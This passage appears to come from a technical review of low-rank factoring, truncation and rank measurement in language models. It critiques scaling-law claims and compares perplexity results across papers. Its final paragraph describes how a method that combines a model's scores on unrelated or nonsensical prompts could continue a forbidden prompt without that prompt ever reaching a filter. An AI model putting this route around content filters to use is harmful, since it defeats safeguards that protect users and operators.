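Janson and colleagues state that the dense models received the number of tokens that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. This law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, describes how to divide a fixed number of operations between model size and training text. The reported step counts do not match this statement. The 780M dense model had 11.6 tokens per parameter, while Wei and colleagues, who followed the same law, used 20. The factored model's 15.6 billion tokens are exactly 20 for each parameter of the dense model, and the same holds at the other two sizes. The factored models seem to have received the number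 of tokens recommended for their dense counterparts, and the dense models seem to have stopped early to use the same number of operations as the factored ones.

A better dense baseline at this budget would be smaller and train on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations would train a dense model with about 595 million parameters on 11.9 billion tokens. If that model did as well as the 780-million-parameter model, factoring would have saved 24% of the parameters instead of 42%.

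Janson and colleagues also report that factored models have lower perplexity than dense models with the same number of parameters. That comparison is also biased towards the factored models, because they had more training. The 454M factored model used 2.4 times as many operations as the 500M dense one.

The factored models took longer to train than the dense models they were paired with. The 454M model trained with Spectron took 36,861 seconds, 19% longer than the 30,974 seconds for the 780M dense model. The gap was 16% for the middle pair and 37% for the smallest. The 454M model was 31% faster per token, but it processed 72% more tokens. Janson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their software, which runs the two small multiplications separately while the dense layers use highly optimised code, and partly to data loading. Spectron added at most 2.4% to the running time of factored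 training with AdamW.

### The claim of 50% cheaper inference

To find the best size for a factored model at each training budget, Janson and colleagues ran 39 training runs with models of 47 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The budgets ranged from 2.2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best number of parameters grew with the budget C as C^0.479, whereas the Chinchilla law gives C^0.49 for dense models. At very large budgets, the best factored model should therefore be smaller than the best dense one. From the gap of 0.011 between the exponents, they calculate that inference would be cheaper by

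1 − 1 / C^0.011.

At 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of current large training runs, this comes to 48%, which they describe as up to 50%.

Most of that figure comes from assuming that both laws have the same constant of proportionality, which makes the two curves meet at C = 1, a budget of one operation. The formula therefore gives a saving of 39% at 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, before any extrapolation to larger budgets. If the budget were counted in units of 10¹⁸ operations, with the constants still equal, the saving at 10²⁶ operations would be 18% instead of 48%, but a real saving cannot depend on the choice of unit.

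The exponents determine only how the saving grows with the budget. The gap of 0.011 between them makes the best factored model another 15% smaller relative to the best dense one as the budget rises from 3.6 × 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶ operations. The saving at the lower budget has to be measured. Janson and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss as a function of size and tokens. At 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, their largest budget, it puts the best factored model at about 440 million parameters. A dense model with 20 tokens per parameter would have about 545 million, so the factored model is 19% smaller. If the trend holds, the saving at 10²⁶ operations would be about 31%. This estimate is rough, because two coefficients of the fit came out at exactly 1,000, which suggests that the fitting procedure stopped at a preset value.

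An exponent gap of 0.011 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the exponents. The fitted formula gives the factored models an exponent of 0.45, against 0.479 from the first method. Janson and colleagues point out that the formula also lowers the exponent for dense models, to 0.46, so the factored models have the lower exponent under both methods. But *Skaling* (2026) finds a much larger disagreement about dense models. On the Farseer collection of training runs, the best number of tokens per parameter fell with the budget as C^−0.14, whereas under the Chinchilla law it rises slightly, as C^0.03. These figures imply size exponents of about 0.57 and 0.485, a difference about eight times as large as the gap that the inference claim depends on.

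Janson and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than current ones and that their results have not been tested at frontier scale. Kimi K3 is nearly 2,000 times as large as their largest factored model.

### Nonlinear factors and added columns

If the nonlinear function between CoLA's factors is a ReLU, the layer multiplies each input x by A D Bᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with a one for each positive entry of Bᵀx and a zero for each negative one. Different tokens therefore pass through different matrices of rank at most r. Janson and colleagues use this form to extend Spectron to CoLA. The bound on ΔW stays the same because D never increases a vector's length. Their derivation holds D fixed during a step, although an update can change which entries of Bᵀx are positive.

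On the 94M model, CoLA had a perplexity of 24.21, Spectron with plain factors 21.86, and the two combined 19.95. The dense 134M model had about 21.5. Combining the two methods gave a further gain, so a better optimiser and a nonlinearity seem to solve different problems. The combination took 29% longer to train than Spectron alone.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LOST*, also use a nonlinearity but add a second path. They draw a random dense matrix and initialise the two factors from its truncated SVD. They also keep the 1% of the matrix's columns with the most weight in the part that the truncation discards. The layer adds the outputs of the factors and of these columns, weighted 0.7 to 0.3, and training adjusts both the factors and the columns.

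Li and colleagues describe this as combining low-rank and sparse matrices, with the sparse part restoring what the low-rank part loses. But a matrix with only a few nonzero columns also has low rank. For a 2,048 × 2,048 projection, 1% is 21 columns, which add at most 21 directions to the output. The columns are also chosen before training, so the choice depends only on the random starting values. They may help mainly by giving some input coordinates a linear path around the nonlinearity.

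At the one-billion-parameter scale, LOST had a perplexity of 15.02 and CoLA 15.76, each with 609 million parameters. The dense model had 15.56 with 1,339 million. All three trained on 13.1 billion tokens, so the factored models also used fewer operations.

Perplexity varies about as much between papers as between methods. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the same designs, all trained on C4, the web text that Li and colleagues also used. The table gives the results at two sizes. Fira, like GaLore, keeps the weights dense, and SLTrain adds scattered single entries to a low-rank matrix.

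| Method | 130M, Li and colleagues | 130M, Shivagunde and colleagues | 350M, Li and colleagues | 350M, Shivagunde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 24.36 | 25.09 | 18.80 | 19.43 |
| GaLore | 25.36 | 25.62 | 18.95 | 19.87 |
| Fira | – | 23.18 | – | 17.40 |
| CoLA | 25.61 | 25.79 | 19.75 | 19.58 |
| SLTrain | 26.04 | 26.48 | 19.42 | 20.64 |
| LOST | 24.05 | – | 18.95 | – |

The dense baseline differs by about 3% between the papers. Li and colleagues took their figures for the dense model, GaLore and SLTrain from earlier publications, so they did not train LOST and its dense baseline side by side. LOST leads the dense model by 1.2% at 130 million parameters, which is too small to mean much, and is slightly behind at 350 million. Its 3.5% lead at one billion is more promising, but the comparison would also need to be repeated.

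Fira beats the ordinary dense model by 8% to 10% without limiting the rank of the weights, so a dense model trained with a standard optimiser is a weak baseline. Janson and colleagues used a stronger one, dense models trained with Muon.

Factoring is only one way to reduce the number of parameters in a layer. A 2024 paper by Qiu and colleagues, *Compute Better Spent*, replaced dense layers with structured matrices and adjusted the initial values and learning rates to suit them. According to Janson and colleagues, who cite the paper, it found that such layers can outperform dense ones at a fixed training budget. Some structured matrices have full rank, so these gains need not depend on a rank limit.

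The methods' ranking by perplexity also differs from their ranking on other tasks. Shivagunde and colleagues tested their models on 11 tasks without further training. CoLA led in several categories at 130 and 350 million parameters, although it ranked fourth and third in perplexity at those sizes. Each result comes from a single run, and many differences on individual tasks are within the margin of error. Validation loss still predicted the average task score well across 90 saved models, with a correlation of about 0.87, so it can separate good models from poor ones but not methods a few percent apart.

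## Measurements of rank in trained models

Dense training of language models mostly does not produce low-rank matrices, even though factored models can come close to dense ones in performance. Rank can be reduced most in query and key projections and in early layers, while feed-forward layers need most of their rank.

### Ways to measure rank

Trained matrices almost always have full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use softer measures of rank, which can disagree widely. The table gives three of them for a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

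| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rank, ε = 0.05 | Singular values above 5% of the largest | 100 |
| ε-rank, ε = 0.2 | Singular values above 20% of the largest | 1 |
| Effective rank | Sum of squared singular values, divided by the largest square | 1.99 |
| Energy rank, 90% | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the sum of squares | 81 |

*Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) uses the ε-rank. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) divides the effective rank by the largest possible rank and calls the result rank utilisation. Rank utilisation needs a baseline because a large square matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of only about a quarter of its size, so a utilisation of 25% can occur without any learned structure.

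None of these measures shows whether a model needs its weak directions. The most direct test is to truncate the matrices and see how much the loss rises.

### Truncating dense language models

González-Martínez and Liu trained dense Llama-style models on educational web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They then truncated every projection inside the transformer blocks without retraining and compared two methods.

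Plain truncation keeps the largest singular values of the weights. The other method, SVD-LLM, also takes account of the layer's inputs, like the method of Fontanari and colleagues. It writes each input as x = Sz, where the coordinates of z are uncorrelated and equally large on average. It then truncates WS instead of W and multiplies the result by S⁻¹. Suppose W = diag(3, 1) and the input coordinates are uncorrelated, with typical sizes 1 and 10. Plain truncation to rank one keeps the first direction and loses an output of typical size 10. SVD-LLM truncates diag(3, 10), so it keeps the second direction and loses an output of typical size 3.

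The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

| Block parameters kept | 135M, plain | 135M, SVD-LLM | 560M, plain | 560M, SVD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.03 | 20.03 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| 90% | 30.31 | 22.86 | 17.10 | 14.33 |
| 80% | 43.56 | 25.01 | 20.61 | 15.68 |
| 70% | 120.20 | 29.00 | 28.62 | 18.17 |
| 50% | 6,204.80 | 52.75 | 581.20 | 36.62 |

Cutting to 90% of the original parameter count, which discards more than half of a square matrix's directions, raised perplexity by 36% to 51% with plain truncation and by 14% with SVD-LLM. Much of the apparent need for high rank therefore comes from measuring error in the weights instead of the outputs, but some of the need is real.

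Comparing a truncated model with a small dense one is a harder test than comparing it with the large original. The 560M model's dimensions imply about 476 million parameters in its blocks and 82 million in its vocabulary matrices. Keeping 60% of the block parameters would leave about 370 million in total, and at that size SVD-LLM gave a perplexity of 23.30. The dense 135M model reached a lower perplexity, 20.03, after training on a quarter as much text. Retraining would recover some of the lost performance, but truncation alone is a poor way to make a small language model.

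Longer training made the matrices harder to compress. Training the 135M model on eight times as much text lowered its perplexity from 20.03 to 15.85. After SVD-LLM cut both versions to 90% of their block parameters, their perplexities were 22.96 and 22.86, so compression erased nearly all the benefit of the extra training. These runs used the common weight decay of 0.1, and any pressure it exerted towards low rank was too weak to keep the matrices as compressible.

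### Training a dense model for later truncation

González-Martínez and Liu's method, SLORR, adds a penalty during training that concentrates each matrix in fewer directions. The main version penalises

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The ratio (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where the σᵢ are a matrix's singular values, is a soft count of the directions the matrix uses. It equals r when the matrix has r equal nonzero singular values, whatever their size. When the ratio is used as a penalty, a small gradient descent step on it enlarges every singular value above (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) and shrinks those below. For diag(3, 1) the threshold is 2.5, so the 3 grows and the 1 shrinks, whereas a step on the nuclear norm would shrink both.

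Computing the gradient requires the product UVᵀ from the singular value decomposition. SLORR approximates this product with matrix multiplications, much as Muon does for its updates, and adds less than 1% to training time on average. The table shows the 560M model after SVD-LLM truncation.

| Penalty strength | 100% kept | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.61 | 14.33 | 18.17 | 36.62 | 475.48 |
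| 0.000005 | 13.38 | 13.52 | 13.97 | 16.35 | 35.58 |
| 0.00001 | 13.76 | 13.93 | 14.37 | 15.93 | 25.46 |

The penalty raises the perplexity of the full model by 6% to 9%, but when the models are truncated to 90% of their block parameters, the penalised ones do better than the unpenalised one. At 50%, the model with the weaker penalty predicted the last word of a passage correctly 32.8% of the time, compared with 13.9% without a penalty and 36.4% for the dense model. At 30%, even the best truncated model does worse than the dense 135M model, despite having about 225 million parameters.

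Before truncation, every increase in the penalty raised perplexity on held-out text, at both model sizes and after longer training. Pushing the matrices towards low rank made them easier to compress but did not improve generalisation in these models, which had at least 20 tokens per parameter.

The optimiser may matter too. González-Martínez and Liu cite work by Dolatabadi and colleagues, who found that language models trained with Muon are more compressible.

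### Dividing a rank budget among layers

Giving every layer the same compression ratio wastes much of the budget, because some layers need far more rank than others. Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025), in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, let gradient descent decide how to divide it:

1. They decompose each projection with a version of the SVD that takes account of typical inputs, and attach a learnable switch to each singular value. All switches start on.
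2. They freeze the model's weights and train only the switches on 3,000 Wikipedia documents. One part of the loss turns switches off, and another keeps the model's internal vectors close to those of the original. A third part discourages gaps, so that neighbouring singular values tend to stay or go together.
3. Once the model reaches the target size, they remove the singular values whose switches are off. If a layer would keep more than the break-even rank, they restore its dense matrix.

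Sundrani and colleagues compared the learned ranks with a uniform ratio and with an earlier search method. The search tries ten preset ratios for one layer at a time and measures perplexity after each. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Ranks | NQ-Open, 90% kept | MMLU, 90% kept | NQ-Open, 80% kept | MMLU, 80% kept |
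|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ratio | 3.4 | 26.3 | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| Layer-by-layer search | 21.2 | 37.6 | 9.3 | 28.1 |
| Learned | 22.1 | 37.8 | 13.5 | 29.3 |

The dense model scored 26.0 on NQ-Open and 41.3 on MMLU. At 90%, choosing different ranks for different layers recovered most of the loss, and the method of choosing made little difference. Learning the ranks helped more at 80%, where the errors from choosing each layer's rank separately add up to more. On Llama-3-8B at 90%, however, the learned ranks scored 44.8 on MMLU and the search scored 49.7, both far below the dense model's 62.1.

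In all the models Sundrani and colleagues examined, the learned ranks compressed early layers and query and key projections the most, and left feed-forward layers largely intact. This pattern limits the total saving. Llama-2-7B has a feed-forward width of 11,008, so its query and key projections hold only about 17% of a block's parameters, and a 20% cut must also compress matrices that tolerate it less well.

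A singular value's size was an imperfect guide to its importance. Switches that could keep any singular values scored about four points higher on NQ-Open at 80% than switches that had to keep the largest.

### Low-rank inputs and low-rank weights

Yu and colleagues proved that attention needs only low-rank projections when its inputs have low rank. If the token vectors lie close to a subspace of dimension r, query, key and value matrices of rank r can approximate the layer's output with an error proportional to the (r+1)th singular value of the input matrix.

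Yu and colleagues tested the idea on Chronos, a family of transformers that forecast time series, and on T5 language models of the same size and architecture. Chronos divides the range of a measured quantity into intervals and gives each interval its own vector. Those vectors end up close to a low-dimensional curve, while the vectors for T5's word pieces spread over many more directions. As the hidden size grew, the ε-rank of the query projections stayed low in Chronos but grew almost in proportion in T5. In a controlled test, they trained Chronos models with embeddings fixed at ranks from 1 to 32, and the ε-rank of the trained attention matrices rose with the embedding rank.

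They then truncated the attention matrices of trained models without any retraining. Both columns of results are relative to the original model.

| Attention parameters kept | Chronos, forecast error on familiar datasets | T5, log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| 57% | 1.003 | 1.290 |
| 39% | 1.009 | 1.544 |
| 24% | 1.053 | 1.652 |
| 15% | 1.991 | 2.530 |

Yu and colleagues report that Chronos loses no performance down to 24%. By this measure, its error at 24% was 5% higher, and 3% higher on datasets outside the training data. T5 had already lost far more at 57%. Since the two architectures are the same, the difference must come from the data and how the models embed them.

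The same theory suggests why early layers compress best. Attention and the nonlinear functions in each block spread the token vectors over more directions, so later layers receive higher-rank inputs. Yu and colleagues call this the flow of ranks. They proved that one attention layer with h heads can raise the k-th singular value of its input to roughly the size of the (k/h)-th, so layers with more heads can spread the inputs faster. The ε-rank of Chronos's query projections did rise with depth. In T5 it rose only at large values of ε, because at small values the early matrices were already close to full rank.

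### Compressing heads together or apart

A layer can be hard to compress as a whole even if each of its heads has low rank. Suppose each of eight heads uses eight directions. If all the heads use the same eight, the combined matrix has rank 8, but if all 64 directions are linearly independent, it has rank 64. Yu and colleagues proved that the same rank is sufficient for any number of heads, but they found that the projections of trained multi-head layers tend to have higher numerical rank. They relate this to sketching, a technique from numerical linear algebra, and suggest that the extra directions make training more stable.

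*DynaCalKV* (Nguyen and Dang, 2026) groups similar heads and compresses each group separately. This saves parameters because each group needs expanding weights only for its own heads. For a key matrix with hidden size 2,048 and 16 heads of size 128, compressing all heads together at rank 512 takes 2.10 million parameters. Four groups of four heads, each at rank 128, take 1.31 million and store the same 512 numbers per token. But the keys in each group can then span only 128 directions, so the heads in a group must have similar keys.

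Nguyen and Dang divide the parameter budget in two stages. They first split it among layers according to Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Within a layer, they cluster the heads by similarity and give each cluster a rank proportional to its sum of squared singular values. They then lower the ranks one step at a time, always where the loss per parameter removed is smallest, until the layer meets its parameter limit.

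The new method used 16% fewer key parameters than ReCalKV in Qwen1.5-1.8B, 18% fewer in Llama-3.2-1B and 65% fewer in SmolLM2-1.7B. ReCalKV, an earlier method, always uses groups of four heads with equal ranks. Nguyen and Dang report that accuracy stayed competitive, but advise caution on long texts for models with grouped-query attention, where heads already share keys. In Qwen1.5, 59 heads were too unlike the others to be grouped, which reduced the saving. They attribute this to the model's larger heads, of size 128 instead of 64.

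They also found that value projections carry much more Fisher information than key projections. This agrees with the ranks that Sundrani and colleagues' switches learned. A key only helps determine where attention goes, while a value carries the content that later layers receive.

### Unused rank in recurrent states

Low rank can also appear in what a model stores while it reads. In its simplest form, linear attention keeps a matrix Sₜ for each head and updates it with every token:

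Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

where kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value. A query q reads from the state by computing Sₜq. Each update has rank one, so the state can reach full rank only after enough tokens with sufficiently varied keys and values.

Nazari and Rusch measured the state matrices in DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention that erases the old information stored under a key before writing to it again. In a model with 370 million parameters, a few directions held most of each state's squared norm. The share of available rank in use varied from head to head, so an average over a layer can hide heads that use far more of their rank.

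They argue that low utilisation also makes reading less reliable. In the worst case, the relative error in the output is at least 1/√u times the relative error in the query, where u is the utilisation. At u = 4%, the error grows at least fivefold, though the increase may be much smaller for typical queries.

To test whether the unused capacity was spare, researchers removed half of the key and query dimensions from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a gated version of the same design, then fine-tuned it briefly. Its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 59.4% to 58.3% with the best method of choosing dimensions, and to 57.8% when they were chosen at random. Since the choice hardly mattered, the model seems to have had more capacity than these tasks required, and the results are only weak evidence that rank-based selection finds the right directions.

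The same halving had a different effect on recall from longer texts, cutting the score from 81.3% to 61.9% on a test of finding a stated fact in 4,096 tokens. Rank that appears unnecessary for next-word prediction can therefore still be needed for recall. Qwen3.5 9B, which combines linear attention with some ordinary attention layers, kept its perfect score after the same cut to its linear layers.

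### Truncating a dense matrix or training a thin one

A task may not need a high-rank matrix even if a dense matrix trained for it performs poorly when truncated to low rank. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) show this in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* for a lens, a tool for interpreting a model's intermediate vectors. The lens multiplies such a vector by a learned matrix and passes the result through the model's frozen output layer to show which next token the model favours at that point. The learned matrix is the identity plus an update. For GPT-2 Small, a dense update has 768 × 768 parameters, and a rank-64 update has a sixth as many.

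The trained dense update was not close to low rank, since its best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of its squared norm. Error here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's, measured at the final layer.

| Update to the lens matrix | Error compared with the dense lens |
|---|---|
| Trained dense, truncated to rank 64 | 54% higher |
| Trained dense, projected onto 64 random directions | More than ten times as high |
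| Trained at rank 64 from the start | Within 7% |

The errors of Pettyjohn and colleagues' dense runs ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across random seeds, so the 7% difference is within that variation but the 54% increase is not. Averaged over all 12 layers, however, the lens trained at rank 64 had an error about 10% higher than the dense one.

The two solutions can differ so much because the lens only has to be accurate on vectors that the model produces, and only in ways that the output layer preserves. Training at rank 64 can search for the best matrix of that rank, whereas truncation minimises error in the weights. A data-aware truncation would probably have done better than 54%. The lens is also simpler than a projection inside a language model, whose output other layers depend on.

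Larger experiments also suggest that training at low rank works better than truncating a trained model. Wei, Moalla and colleagues trained language models whose feed-forward layers had 63% of their usual parameters, and perplexity rose by 3% to 5%. In González-Martínez and Liu's experiments, truncating models to 90% of their block parameters raised perplexity by at least 14%. The two studies used different models and data, but the gap is large. Yu and colleagues also found that training Chronos at low rank from the start was more robust than truncating it. They used ranks that increase with depth to match the flow of ranks.

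### Low rank in a model's outputs

Some low-rank structure can be detected without access to the weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues inferred the hidden size of deployed models from their outputs, using the softmax bottleneck, which limits the rank of next-token scores to the hidden size.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* studies a model's predictions beyond the next token. It uses a table with one row for each opening text and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the model's score for that token after the opening and the continuation. The hidden size caps the rank of each continuation's block of columns, but the full table can have a much higher rank because it contains many blocks.

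Matrices of rank 5 to 500 approximated these tables well for a wide range of open models, with up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. The error fell with rank in nearly the same way when the table had 16 times fewer entries, so the pattern is unlikely to come from too small a sample. For OLMo-7B, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.54. If that held over 10,000 directions, the first 500 would contain about three quarters of the squared norm. This is a strong concentration with a long tail, so "approximately low rank" describes these tables more loosely than it does the next-token scores.

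The structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pretraining, so the model learns it and it is not a product of the architecture. The paper's generation method uses this structure to continue a target prompt. It writes the prompt as a weighted sum of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts and combines the model's scores on those. The continuations were coherent, and their next-token distributions were closer to the real model's than those of earlier training checkpoints were. A user could in principle use this method to continue a forbidden prompt without submitting that prompt to a filter.
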